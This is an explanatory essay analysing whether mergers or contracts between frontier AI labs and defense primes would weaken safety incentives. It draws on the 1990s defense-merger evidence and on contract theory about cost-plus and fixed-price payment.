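# Would mergers between frontier AI labs and defense primes weaken safety incentives?

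## The firms, the contracts and a test of when safety pays

Frontier AI labs train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Defense primes hold major military contracts directly with the government and manage the subcontractors who supply the parts. The two industries have grown closer in the United States. The labs now sell to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the current administration also calls the Department of War), one of them works with a weapons maker, and since February 2026 another has belonged to a rocket company with large government contracts. Closer combinations are easy to imagine, and the question is whether they would weaken a lab's reasons to be safe, leaving it less careful, less open about risks or in more of a hurry.

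Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Department of Defense awards $800 million to leading firms* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four US labs that matter most here. Anthropic makes the Claude models, Google makes Gemini, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and is now the AI unit of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company.

The best-known primes are older and have much closer ties to the state. Lockheed Martin builds fighter jets and missiles, RTX builds missiles and jet engines, and Boeing builds warplanes and airliners. Some newer contractors, including Palantir and Anduril, sell software and drones as much as heavy hardware. SpaceX is also a defense contractor, but a very different company from Lockheed Martin. It sells internet service to millions of ordinary customers, though Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline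 for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes a multibillion-dollar business that grew on government contracts.

### Four degrees of integration

Much of the argument about "mergers" between labs and military suppliers is about looser links, so it helps to distinguish four degrees of linkage, from loose to complete.

The loosest tie is a military contract, under which the lab sells to the Pentagon and stays independent. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that on 14 July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI for contracts worth up to $200 million each. They were to develop "agentic" workflows, which are chains of tasks that an AI system carries out with some independence. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) went through more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which The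 Intercept had sued to obtain. The four companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to warfighting, and all four agreements provided for a two-way exchange of information with the military, so even the loosest tie involves more than selling a finished product.

The headline contract values are ceilings, and the money committed can be much less. When OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, the department legally committed just under $2 million at the time of the award, about one percent of the ceiling (Breaking Defense, 2025). Contracts also change quickly. OpenAI reached a further agreement on 27 February 2026, which its *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes as covering advanced AI systems in classified environments. Fortune (2026) reported that the same week ended with the apparent cancellation of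 Anthropic's government contracts after a public dispute.

The next degree is a partnership with a contractor. On 4 December 2024 OpenAI and Anduril announced that they would combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's hardware and software, at first to defend against drones. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), the plan included training OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats. Each company keeps its own owners and budget, but the lab's model becomes a component in another company's military system, and the lab may be one step further from the soldier who uses it.

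A shareholding goes further, since the contractor then gains or loses with the lab. The clearest dated example is SpaceX's agreement in July 2025 to invest about $2 billion in xAI (Bloomberg Government, *Elon Musk Turns to Tesla and SpaceX to Fuel His AI Ambitions*, 2025). The money was part of a $5 billion share sale (DealStreetAsia, *SpaceX to invest $2b in Musk's xAI startup*). The stake also appears in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before the company listed its shares. At the end of 2025 xAI had issued 175.0 million shares of one class of preferred stock, but only 120.1 million are counted as outstanding in the accounts because SpaceX itself held the rest. At $36.56 each, SpaceX's roughly 55 million shares come to $2.0 billion.

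This is a weaker example than it looks, because Musk already controlled both companies, so the investment gave the buyer little new influence. No traditional prime is publicly known to hold a stake in a frontier lab. Lockheed Martin (2026) raised the capacity of its venture capital fund from $400 million to $1 billion in April 2026, but its announcement names no frontier lab. A frontier lab's parent can also own part of a defense contractor. Google, which owns one frontier lab, is among the SpaceX investors who hold rights under a 2020 shareholders' agreement, and SpaceX owns another frontier lab.

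The last degree is a full merger, in which one owner controls both businesses. SpaceX and xAI merged on 2 February 2026, when xAI became a wholly owned subsidiary. Here too, Musk already controlled both companies. No independent prime has yet bought an independent frontier lab.

Some ties fall outside the four. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Each monthly payment is more than six times the ceiling on Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon contract. On paper this is an ordinary commercial purchase, but it also makes Anthropic dependent on a contractor that owns a competing lab. The formal degree of integration is therefore only a rough guide to who has leverage over whom.

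### Mergers, buyers and ways of paying

Economists sort mergers by what the two firms sell. In a horizontal merger they sell the same thing, so the market loses a competitor, as it would if OpenAI bought Anthropic. In a vertical merger a supplier joins its customer. If Lockheed Martin bought OpenAI, the number of frontier labs would stay the same, but one would answer to a company that builds weapons and wants to put AI in them. The new owner might keep the lab's best models for its own products or stop buying from the lab's rivals.

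The distinction matters for safety because an argument about fewer competitors does not apply to a merger that removes none. Real deals can be a mixture. Lockheed Martin's subsidiary Astris AI helps other companies adopt AI, so if Lockheed bought a lab, the two would overlap a little. But Astris AI does not train frontier models, and a merger between a lab and a prime is mostly vertical.

A second idea from economics is monopsony, a market with one buyer, or one so dominant that it can largely set the terms. The market for advanced warplanes is close to this because the Pentagon is the only large domestic customer and American makers need government permission to sell abroad. If the Pentagon dislikes a supplier's terms, the supplier has few other buyers.

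Labs depend much less on government revenue than defense contractors do. Dubach, in a chart on a personal blog, puts the government's share of revenue at 92.5 percent for Lockheed Martin, 55 percent for RTX, 53.7 percent for Palantir and 35.8 percent for Boeing, against 5 percent for OpenAI and 2 percent for Anthropic. These figures are rough (Boeing's is its defense business as a share of sales), and the labs' revenue has been changing fast, but the gap is wide enough that moderate errors wouldn't close it. Lockheed Martin would lose most of its business if it lost the Pentagon, while a lab would lose one customer among many. A merger would put the lab inside a company with much more to lose from offending that customer.

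Contracts also differ in who pays when work costs more than expected. Suppose the Pentagon and a contractor expect a job to cost $100 million and agree on a profit of $8 million. Under a fixed-price contract, the Pentagon pays $108 million whatever the job costs, so if it costs $130 million, the contractor loses $22 million. Under a cost-plus contract, the Pentagon repays the costs its auditors allow and adds a fee. If they allow all $130 million, the contractor receives $138 million and still makes $8 million.

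Now put a safety test that costs $10 million into the same job, and suppose everything else goes to plan. Under the fixed price the contractor's $8 million profit becomes a $2 million loss. Under cost-plus the profit stays at $8 million, provided the auditors accept the test as a legitimate cost. (They may not, and the contractor may have to argue for it.)

Labs' military work has not so far followed the cost-plus pattern, at least where the terms are public. The Pentagon's notice of OpenAI's June 2025 award, reproduced by the government contracts database HigherGov, describes a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement". An "other transaction" falls outside most of the normal purchasing rules, and the Pentagon uses it to bring in companies that would find those rules a burden. Because the amount is fixed, the payment does not automatically rise if OpenAI runs an extra test on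 the project.

### What counts as a safety incentive

A safety incentive is anything that makes a firm gain or lose by taking care, disclosing risks, or waiting. It depends on the firm's situation, not on how sincerely the firm cares about safety. Two labs with equally worried staff can face different incentives if one has customers who insist on testing and the other has a customer who insists on delivery by a fixed date.

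Most people associate safety with caution, which includes testing, delay and refusal. A lab might test a model before release, for example by trying to get it to help with a cyberattack. It might hold back a finished model until engineers have fixed what the tests found, or refuse to let a customer use the model for some purpose, such as choosing targets without a human decision. Testing takes staff time and computing power, delay postpones sales, and refusal may lose the customer.

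Disclosure means that a firm tells outsiders what it knows about the risks. A lab can publish test results, report accidents to a regulator, let independent researchers examine a model, or warn a customer that a system fails under certain conditions. A lab's disclosure may not reflect its caution. It might test a model thoroughly but publish nothing, perhaps because the results are secret, or it might publish long reports on rather thin testing. The two are still connected, because a customer who cannot see how much care a firm takes has no reason to pay extra for it.

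A firm races when it moves faster than it would if no rival were trying to get there first. A quick release alone is not evidence of racing, because the model may simply be ready. A lab is racing if it would have waited had it been sure that nobody else would take the customers, the contract or the prestige in the meantime.

A merger could strengthen some safety practices and weaken others. A lab might slow down after a merger but also stop publishing, or test more but refuse less. An overall verdict of "safer" or "less safe" would hide these differences, so it is better to track each practice separately.

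### The testing condition

Suppose a lab has a model nearly ready and must choose whether to run one more safety test. Let p be the chance of a serious accident if it skips the test, and L the loss the firm itself would bear if the accident happened. If the lab skips the test, its expected profit is its normal profit minus pL.

Running the test changes four things. Buyers may pay more for visible safety, by an amount R. The chance of an accident falls by q, so the expected loss is now (p − q)L. The test costs c, of which the firm pays a share b. And the release slips by d months, each of which costs the firm W in lost profit. Subtract one expected profit from the other and both the normal profit and p drop out, which leaves the testing condition. The firm runs the test if

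R + qL ≥ bc + dW

The left side is what the firm gains from the test and the right side is what it gives up. The term p disappears, so on this account a firm with a very dangerous product has no more reason to run the test than a firm with a fairly safe one, if the test would cut the chance of an accident by the same amount for both and the other terms are equal.

Here is a base case, in millions of dollars. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not estimate any real lab's position.

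| Term | Meaning | Base case | Value at which the firm is indifferent, other terms unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | what buyers pay for visible safety | 7 | 6 |
| q | fall in the chance of an accident | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| L | loss the firm itself would bear | 100 | 80 |
| b | share of the test's cost the firm pays | 1 | 1.1 (impossible, as a share cannot exceed 1) |
| c | cost of the test | 10 | 11 |
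| d | delay, in months | 1 | 2 |
| W | profit lost per month of delay | 1 | 2 |

The left side is 7 + 0.05 × 100 = 12. The right side is 1 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 11. The gain exceeds the cost by 1, so the firm runs the test. The margin is deliberately narrow to make the effect of a change easy to see, so a flip from "test" to "no test" in this example doesn't show how easily a real lab would flip. The example can show which way a change pushes the decision and roughly which other changes could offset it.

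The most important restriction is that L counts only the firm's own loss. Suppose the accident would do $2 billion of damage in total. Cutting its chance by five percentage points is then worth $100 million to the public, ten times the cost of the test, but the firm counts only the $5 million reduction in its own expected loss. So the condition predicts what a profit-seeking firm would do, and it can fail for a test that nearly everyone else would want.

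It also assumes that a firm runs a test exactly when the test is profitable, which is a simplification. Founders and staff may insist on a test because they think it is right, and managers may skip a profitable one because their bonus depends on the release date. A merger can therefore affect testing just by changing who makes the decision. And q is very hard to estimate for AI. Engineers can fire a rocket engine on a stand many times and count the failures, but nobody has a comparable record of serious accidents with frontier models. A lab that wants to release a model can therefore sincerely persuade itself that one more test would find nothing.

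The same comparison covers other kinds of caution with small changes. If a lab is considering refusing a military use, c becomes the profit on the contract it would lose, and R becomes whatever its other customers and its staff would give it in return for refusing. Secrecy affects R, since buyers cannot reward caution they cannot see. Racing affects W, since a month's delay costs more when a rival is about to release. Each of the following sections changes one term and keeps the others at their base values.

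## What the defense mergers of the 1990s did to competition and contracts

Many American weapons makers merged in the 1990s, and economists have since measured how the mergers changed the Pentagon's contracts. Their findings are relevant to two terms in the testing condition. A firm's monthly loss from delay, W, is smaller when no rival can take the work, and its share of a test's cost, b, is smaller when the Pentagon repays its expenses.

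### The "Last Supper" and the deals that followed

Military budgets fell from the mid-1980s, and spending on equipment fell fastest. Hensel (2007) calculated in *An Empirical Analysis of the Patterns in Defense Industry Consolidation* that the procurement budget shrank by 67 percent after inflation between 1985 and 1996, while defense spending as a whole shrank by 35 percent. Contractors had far more factory space than their orders required.

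In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, told the heads of the largest contractors at a dinner that budgets would fall much further. The industry nicknamed the dinner the "Last Supper". Kitfield's *The End of Merger Mania* reports that the guests were told fewer than half of their companies would survive, and that each line of business could support at most two suppliers, down from five or six. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998), an internal Pentagon study from 1993 concluded that the country needed two makers of fighter aircraft instead of five, and one bomber builder instead of three.

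Aspin and Perry refused to choose which companies would survive, but the Pentagon helped pay for the mergers. From July 1993 it covered contractors' restructuring costs if the expected savings exceeded those costs. By September 1996 it had paid $179.2 million and estimated its savings at $346.7 million, although Hensel notes that several mergers saved much less than the companies had forecast.

*The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) lists the four largest deals between top contractors, all of which took place between 1994 and 1997. Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, and Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995. In 1997 Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon bought Hughes Aircraft and the defense business of Texas Instruments. The five largest contractors' share of the Pentagon's contract dollars rose from 21.7 percent in 1990 to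 31.3 percent in 2000.

The common claim that 51 prime contractors became five, which the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) repeats, probably exaggerates the consolidation. In 1998, Air & Space Forces Magazine used the same numbers for five large companies and the 51 firms that had become part of them since 1984. Some of those 51 were subcontractors, and the magazine's five included Litton where the Pentagon's list has General Dynamics. Counts by type of weapon are more informative. According to the Pentagon, between 1990 and 1998 the number of American suppliers fell from 13 to 3 for tactical missiles and from 8 to 3 for fixed-wing aircraft, but only from 8 to 5 for satellites.

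The "Last Supper" dinner gets too much credit for the defense mergers. Between 1985 and 1988, ten of the Pentagon's top sixty contractors bought, or sold themselves to, another firm in the industry, according to a 2008 study by Barry Watts quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Defense industry consolidation geared up well before the "Last Supper"* (2022). Many companies already found the government an unrewarding customer with too much power over them. Hensel also found that the yearly number of defense mergers from 1992 to 2004 correlated slightly more strongly with the number of mergers in the rest of the economy (0.65) than with the previous year's procurement spending (−0.61).

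The correlation with the wider economy looks far stronger when measured in dollars, at 0.94, but it rests on thirteen yearly observations, and 2000 is far higher than any other year in both series. The safest reading is that falling budgets and a merger boom both mattered. The top five's share stayed roughly flat for nine years and then began to climb in 1994, so the dinner, or the budget news delivered there, probably did speed up consolidation. For AI, this suggests that a rising stock market might be enough to set off a wave of mergers, even without a shrinking budget.

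### Measuring what a merger does to contracts

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A market with a single seller scores 100² = 10,000 points, and one with ten equal sellers scores 1,000. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If two firms with 10 percent each merge, their contribution rises from 10² + 10² = 200 points to 20² = 400, an increase of 200.

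Carril and Duggan, economists then at Stanford, used the Pentagon's records of prime contracts worth at least $25,000 from 1985 to 2001. They sorted the 4.3 million entries into 97 product markets, such as guided missiles, ships, and research and development.

Comparing concentrated markets with unconcentrated ones would mislead, because the same thing can cause both concentration and less competitive bidding. A company that invents a much better radar wins more contracts, and officials may stop asking for rival bids because they know who would win. Carril and Duggan avoided this problem by using the fact that one merger affects different markets very differently, depending on what the two firms sold beforehand. For each market, they calculated how far the index would rise if the merger changed only who owned what, and used only that part of the rise to estimate the effect on contracts.

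The merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta shows how much the markets differed:

| Market | Lockheed's share before | Martin Marietta's share before | Predicted rise in the index | Actual rise a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missiles | 21.62% | 4.86% | 210 points | about 400 |
| Research and development | 10.56% | 8.95% | 189 points | about 300 |
| Weapons (guns and similar) | 0.02% | 20.68% | about 1 point | about 60 |

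Martin Marietta was a big seller of guns, but Lockheed sold almost none, so their merger removed no real competitor in that market. If mergers change how the Pentagon buys, missile contracts should have changed much more than gun contracts.

On average, the four mergers reduced competition for Pentagon contracts. Carril and Duggan estimate that a merger between two firms that each hold 10 percent of a market raises the share of dollars the Pentagon awards without competition, or after a single bid, by 6.8 percentage points, from an average of 42 percent. They estimate that it also moves 5.1 percent of dollars from fixed-price to cost-plus contracts, which is a large change because cost-plus contracts made up only about 15 percent of dollars on average.

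These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply a range of about 2 to 12 points for the first effect and 1 to 10 for the second. The finding on cost-plus contracts is less robust. It shrinks to just under 4 points and becomes only marginally significant when the analysis allows goods, services and research to follow separate trends. In their appendix, Carril and Duggan also accounted for each market's trend before 1994. This cut the estimated direct effect of the mergers on competition by about 40 percent, though it remained clearly above zero.

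The Pentagon competed 70.5 percent of its contract awards and changes in 1990 and 77.4 percent in 2000, during a decade of purchasing reform. But the study found that competition in markets with more merging competitors fell behind that in other markets.

Carril and Duggan used a blocked merger to test whether the mergers caused these changes or companies had merged in the markets where they expected easier terms. Lockheed Martin agreed to merge with Northrop Grumman in 1997, but the government stopped the deal the next year. If companies had merely anticipated easier terms, no-bid and single-bid awards should have risen in the markets where the two overlapped even without the merger, but they did not.

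The test is a good one, but it rests on a single unusual deal and only three years of data after the merger would have taken effect. A second test therefore applied the same analysis to randomly invented mergers between top contractors. Of these, 4 percent produced a result as strong as the real one for competition, and 7.6 percent did for contract type. This supports the finding on competition quite well and the finding on cost-plus contracts a little less.

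### Costs, and the things nobody measured

When Raytheon and Hughes were still rivals for missile contracts, the Pentagon's chief buyer, Paul Kaminski, said that their competition had cut Hughes's original price by 70 percent. But Carril and Duggan found no significant rise in costs after the mergers reduced competition. In the markets that the mergers had concentrated most, total spending fell relative to other markets, and officials modified contracts less often.

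They also followed 194 major weapons programs, 118 of them run by contractors that merged. After a merger, a program's total cost rose by 1 to 2 percent compared with programs at other firms. The margin of error is about 11 points in either direction, so this rise is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the data do not exclude a rise of 10 percent. Hensel had earlier examined 28 weapons programs and found that cost estimates fell significantly after a merger for about 40 percent of them and rose significantly for 14 to 21 percent. That study had no control group of unaffected programs, so I'd give it less weight.

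Carril and Duggan attribute the steady costs mainly to the Pentagon's power as a buyer. The Pentagon is often the only customer, and a contractor that overcharges on one contract risks losing the next. They concede that the merged firms may also have become more efficient, and they cannot separate the two explanations with their data.

In 1998 the only two shipyards that still specialized in destroyers teamed up with Lockheed Martin and submitted the sole bid for the Navy's $25 billion DD-21 destroyer program. The partnership eliminated competition for the contract even though the shipyards had not merged. According to Kitfield, Pentagon officials then delayed the deadline and pushed the companies into two competing teams.

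Carril and Duggan's study did not measure safety. The main contract records contain no costs, quantities or measures of performance, according to NBER's *DoD Contractor Mergers Upped Use of No-Bid, Cost-Plus Deals* (2018), and they don't record accidents or failed tests either. Carril and Duggan suggest that a contractor with fewer rivals might leave its price unchanged but cut back on field testing, so the Pentagon would pay the same for a worse product. They find the drop in contract changes and cancellations only partially reassuring. It is even weaker evidence about safety, because a weapon can meet every term of its contract and still be dangerous to use.

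The study also excludes classified contracts, which made up 1.4 percent of the Pentagon's contract dollars in those years. The omission hardly matters for 1990s weapons makers, but it would matter more for AI labs, since some of their military work is classified.

The direct implications for the testing condition are modest. Suppose the Pentagon pays the whole cost of a test under a cost-plus contract and none of it under a fixed-price contract. If 5 percent of a firm's dollars move to cost-plus, its average b falls from 1 to 0.95, and the $10 million test in the base case costs the firm $9.5 million. The $500,000 saving favors testing if cost-plus contracts encourage safety work, which is disputable. Weaker competition has mixed effects. A contractor that expects no rival bid loses less by waiting, which lowers W, but its customer has no other supplier to turn to if the contractor skimps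 on testing, which may lower R.

### How the government came to resist defense mergers

Officials let most of the 1990s deals through. The Justice Department challenged Raytheon's two purchases in 1997 but allowed them once the companies had agreed to sell certain divisions. It took a harder line on the proposed merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, and sued to stop it on 23 March 1998. In its brief, the department warned of "unprecedented vertical and horizontal concentration in the defense industry". The Pentagon supported the suit. Joel Klein, the department's antitrust chief, told the Senate that June that the $11.6 billion deal was the largest acquisition the department had ever challenged. Lockheed withdrew in July, before the case came to trial.

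The Pentagon also changed its message. Lexington Institute's *The Next “Last Supper” Will Be The Last “Last Supper”* describes a later breakfast at which Ashton Carter, then the department's head of purchasing, told executives that the Pentagon saw no need for more mergers among the major contractors. But large deals continued. Lockheed's $9 billion purchase of the helicopter maker Sikorsky in 2015 was the industry's largest deal in 20 years, according to VanderMey (2015) in *A new wave of defense deals is coming*.

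A later court challenge concerned a vertical merger, Lockheed's agreement to buy Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines for missiles, for $4.4 billion. On 25 January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, sued to block the purchase. *Defense Industrial Base* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that the FTC had not litigated a defense case in decades. Lockheed gave up the deal on 13 February, according to a notice cited by the law firm Clifford Chance (2022). Two days later the Pentagon published its report on competition, which called for closer scrutiny of any further defense mergers.

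The Pentagon had little capacity to provide that scrutiny. GAO found that it assessed only about 40 of roughly 400 defense mergers a year between 2018 and 2022, and that the responsible office had two or three staff. Of the 198 deals the Pentagon assessed, 180 went ahead unchallenged and the antitrust agencies blocked three. In February 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative John Garamendi pressed the Pentagon to be more open about its assessments, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers urge DOD to play larger role in scrutinizing mergers* (2024). By April 2025 the department had not fully carried out any of GAO's four recommendations, and its own review had found that the merger office was understaffed.

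A merger between a frontier lab and a prime would far exceed the size above which companies must report most deals to the antitrust agencies, which was $111.4 million in 2023. Those agencies decide whether to oppose a merger, and the Pentagon only advises them, much as any other customer would. Agency officials told GAO that they consider national security or innovation only where they can link it to a loss of competition. If a merger made a lab less careful but left competition intact, the agencies would have no ground to oppose it.

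The Pentagon's merger policy covers national security as well as competition, but in the nine assessments GAO examined, officials always considered competition and never considered national security as a separate question. Since December 2024 they have had a new guide that lists 18 kinds of risk. But the department rarely checks what happens after a deal closes. Over ten years it monitored the results of only two mergers, both at the request of the antitrust agencies.

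### Why a lab and a prime are a different case

A merger between a lab and a prime would be mostly vertical, while the 1990s evidence on contracts comes from mergers between companies that sold competing products. If a lab with 25 percent of the market for frontier models joined a prime that sells none, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would rise by 2 × 25 × 0 = 0 points, as in the gun market when Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta. Based on Carril and Duggan's estimates, we would expect no shift toward no-bid awards or cost-plus contracts. We can therefore learn a lot from their results about one lab buying another, but very little about Lockheed Martin buying OpenAI.

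The Department of Defense lists three ways a vertical merger can harm competition. The merged firm may refuse to sell a vital part to its rivals, charge them more for it, or learn their secrets by supplying them. The department says defense is unusually exposed to refusals to sell, because the Pentagon is often the only buyer for a product. In the Lockheed and Northrop case, one worry was that Lockheed would gain control of electronics that Boeing needed for its own planes. Lockheed replied that the Pentagon could monitor its choice of suppliers, and that it already bought the mission computers for its F-16 fighter from Raytheon.

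Customers may also choose to leave. In April 1996 the head of McDonnell Douglas announced that it would stop buying jet fighter parts from Loral, an electronics maker, once Lockheed Martin owned Loral. According to Hensel, Kaminski replied that this could raise the planes' cost or lower their quality. A lab owned by a prime could lose business in the same way. If Lockheed Martin owned the lab, for example, RTX or Boeing might not want to send it technical data. The direct loss would be small because military customers provide little of a lab's revenue, but the lab would depend more on its owner for the military work it kept.

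The effect on choice could be more serious for safety. A prime that owns a lab can put that lab's model into its weapons without comparing it with others. The Pentagon then buys the finished system without holding a separate contest that a rival lab could win by showing its model was better tested. Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, gave a similar warning in 1996 about contractors that shut out independent component makers. Kent Kresa, who ran Northrop Grumman, answered in 1998 that a contractor doing this would "cut its own throat" by losing access to new ideas. Kresa was trying to complete a merger at the time, but his argument has some force for AI, where a model can fall behind its rivals within months.

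Regulators have sometimes allowed a vertical merger with conditions. In 2018 a large contractor bought an important maker of missile components, and the FTC required it to treat rival missile makers fairly. Pentagon officials will monitor the company for 20 years and can inspect its documents and facilities and interview its staff. A similar agreement could require a prime to keep its lab's models available to competitors, but it wouldn't stop the lab from cutting its safety testing.

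The Pentagon also has much less power as a buyer over today's independent labs than it had over the primes of the 1990s. Carril and Duggan's explanation for steady costs depends on that power, because it assumes that suppliers cannot risk offending the Pentagon. A lab owned by a prime would be closer to the primes' position.

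## How paying a contractor's costs changes its safety effort

The shift toward cost-plus contracts after the 1990s mergers matters for safety only if the form of payment affects how careful a supplier is. Economists have studied that question since the 1980s, mostly with power companies, prisons and weapons in mind. A supplier that keeps every dollar it saves has a reason to cut precautions its customer cannot check. Reimbursing its costs greatly weakens that incentive, but also gives it less reason to cut waste.

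### Why a fixed price tempts a supplier to skimp

Jean Tirole, a French economist, won the Nobel prize in 2014 for work on market power and regulation. Tirole (2014), in *Market Failures and Public Policy*, writes a supplier's net return from a contract as

t = a − bC

where a is a fixed payment and C is what the job costs. The coefficient b is 0 under a cost-plus contract, 1 under a fixed price, and somewhere between when the two sides share the cost. It is the same b as in the testing condition, because a test that adds c to the cost of the job lowers the supplier's return by bc.

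Governments like fixed prices because they can see what a job cost but not how hard the supplier tried to keep the cost down. Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont modeled this problem in 1986, and *Jean Tirole* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2014) presents a simplified version. The job costs C = β − e, where β reflects the firm's initial efficiency and e is its manager's effort to save money. Effort costs the manager Ψ(e), and each further saving is harder to find than the last. Under the payment formula above, the manager's gain is a − b(β − e) − Ψ(e), which is largest when Ψ′(e) = b. The manager therefore works until the next dollar of savings would take b dollars' worth of effort. If Ψ(e) = e²/20, in millions of dollars, then e = 10b. The manager finds $10 million of savings under a fixed price, $5 million if the buyer bears half the cost, and none under cost-plus.

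Some savings are harmless, such as buying bolts from a cheaper supplier, but others make the product worse. Tirole warns that a firm that bears all its own costs will be tempted to skimp on quality, so the buyer must monitor quality more closely.

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) traces the temptation to contracts that set a price but cannot foresee everything. The contractor can lower its costs in ways the contract doesn't forbid, and it ignores the harm to quality. Suppose it finds a change that would save $10 million, do $8 million of harm to the buyer and take $3 million worth of managers' time. The contractor gains $7 million by making the change, so it goes ahead even though the two sides together lose $1 million. Now suppose it could develop an improvement worth $10 million to the buyer with $6 million worth of managers' time. To get any extra money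 for it, the contractor must renegotiate the contract, and in the model the two sides split the gain equally. The contractor would receive $5 million for $6 million of work, so it doesn't develop the improvement.

Their main application is prisons. ESMOR, a private company, won a contract to run an immigration detention center in New Jersey by bidding well below a competitor, partly because it planned to pay its guards less. The contract described the kinds of workers it had to hire, but ESMOR still hired former warehouse guards. It also told guards not to share information with the government officials on site. When a riot broke out on 18 June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The immigration service had failed to enforce even the terms that ESMOR plainly broke, so a more detailed contract might not have helped much.

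Hart and colleagues think weapons are a much easier case, because a buyer can write precise performance requirements. An AI model is harder to specify than a missile. A test range can show whether a missile reaches its target, but a model might pass every test in its contract and then behave dangerously in a situation nobody thought to list. A buyer might fall back on requirements like the accreditation standards for prisons, which mostly required written policies without specifying their content. A clause requiring a lab to maintain "a safety testing procedure" would have the same weakness.

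The problem also arises inside a firm, where people divide their attention between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show that rewarding a task the manager can measure draws effort away from one the manager can't. Their example is that teachers paid by test scores may stop teaching anything the tests leave out. A flat wage can then be better than a bonus, even one based on an accurate measure. An outsider can easily check an AI developer's delivery date and benchmark scores, but can't easily tell whether its safety team looked seriously for dangerous behavior. By the same logic, a concern for quality can justify cost-plus contracts, an argument Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to Laffont and Tirole.

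The case for flat pay depends on people doing some of the work willingly. That is plausible for safety researchers, many of whom chose the job because they worry about the risks, but less so for a manager who regards testing as a formality. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also supports splitting the work, so that one group has strong incentives for what can be measured and another, on flatter pay, does the rest. The Pentagon could do this by buying a model at a fixed price and paying for its safety testing separately on a cost-plus basis.

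### What changes when the buyer repays the costs

When a firm builds a classified model for the Pentagon alone, other customers cannot see how careful it is and the Pentagon pays no premium for visible safety, so R falls from 7 to 0. With the other terms at their base values, the left side of the testing condition is 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5. Under a fixed price, the firm bears the test's full cost (b = 1), so the right side is 10 + 1 = 11 and the firm skips the test. Under cost-plus, the Pentagon repays the full cost (b = 0), so the right side is only the $1 million cost of delay and the firm runs the test. The two sides are equal when b is 0.4, so the Pentagon would have to repay at least 60 percent of the test's cost for the firm to run it.

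Cost-plus can also reduce the left side, because L, the firm's own loss, shrinks if the Pentagon repays the cost of investigating an accident and redesigning the product. With R and b at zero, the firm runs the test only if qL is at least 1, so L must be at least 20. In this example, the Pentagon could cover up to 80 percent of the firm's loss and the test would still be worthwhile for the firm.

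A firm with b = 0 would also run a $500 million test as readily as a $10 million one, provided the delay was the same and the auditors approved. In the earlier example, where an accident would do $2 billion of damage, the test was worth $100 million to the public, so the $500 million test would waste $400 million. Repayment also doesn't guarantee good testing. The Pentagon can repay salaries and computing bills, but it can't easily tell whether the engineers were trying to find problems or just filling in forms.

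Tirole's theory shows why comparing the safety records of firms on the two kinds of contract could mislead. If a buyer lets suppliers choose, efficient firms will tend to pick the fixed price, which lets them keep their savings, and inefficient firms will prefer the protection of cost-plus. If badly run firms also have more accidents, cost-plus will look more dangerous even if it makes every firm more careful.

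### The prize for winning

Within a single cost-plus contract, a contractor has little financial reason to hurry, but a weapon usually goes through several contracts. *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition* (Dominy, Arnold and colleagues, 2013), a paper from a research institute that advises the Pentagon, describes the usual sequence. Firms compete for the contract to develop a weapon, and the winner then receives a series of fixed-price contracts to produce it, often for years or decades.

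Those production contracts are unusually profitable. The Pentagon negotiates the price of each batch before it knows what the previous one cost, so a contractor that finds a cheaper way to build the weapon keeps the savings for a while. *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation* (Rogerson, 1989) argues that these profits act as a prize for innovation, and that military purchasing has to work this way. Rogerson used stock-market data to estimate the prizes on twelve major aerospace projects and found them large.

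Competition for a production contract can restore the pressure to hurry that cost-plus removes. Suppose the firm in the last example is competing for production work that would bring $200 million in profit, and each month of delay cuts its chance of winning by three percentage points. Each month of delay now costs the firm another $6 million in expected profit, so W rises from 1 to 7. The Pentagon still repays the whole cost of the test, but the firm skips it because the right side is now 7 and the left side is only 5.

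After the firm has won, the prize encourages safety. Dominy and colleagues note that the contractor earns it batch by batch, and that the Pentagon can cut its order, end the program or bring in a second producer if the work goes badly. If an accident would lead the Pentagon to cancel the whole $200 million of future profit, L rises from 100 to 300 and the left side rises to 15. Production is fixed-price, so the right side returns to 11, and the firm runs a test it would have skipped without future sales to protect.

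The prize gives the Pentagon less leverage over systems it buys only once. Dominy and colleagues cite satellites, which a firm may design and build under a single contract. A classified model that a lab hands over once would be similar. If the Pentagon instead renewed its access every year, the lab would risk losing the business at each renewal.

### Two shuttle contracts

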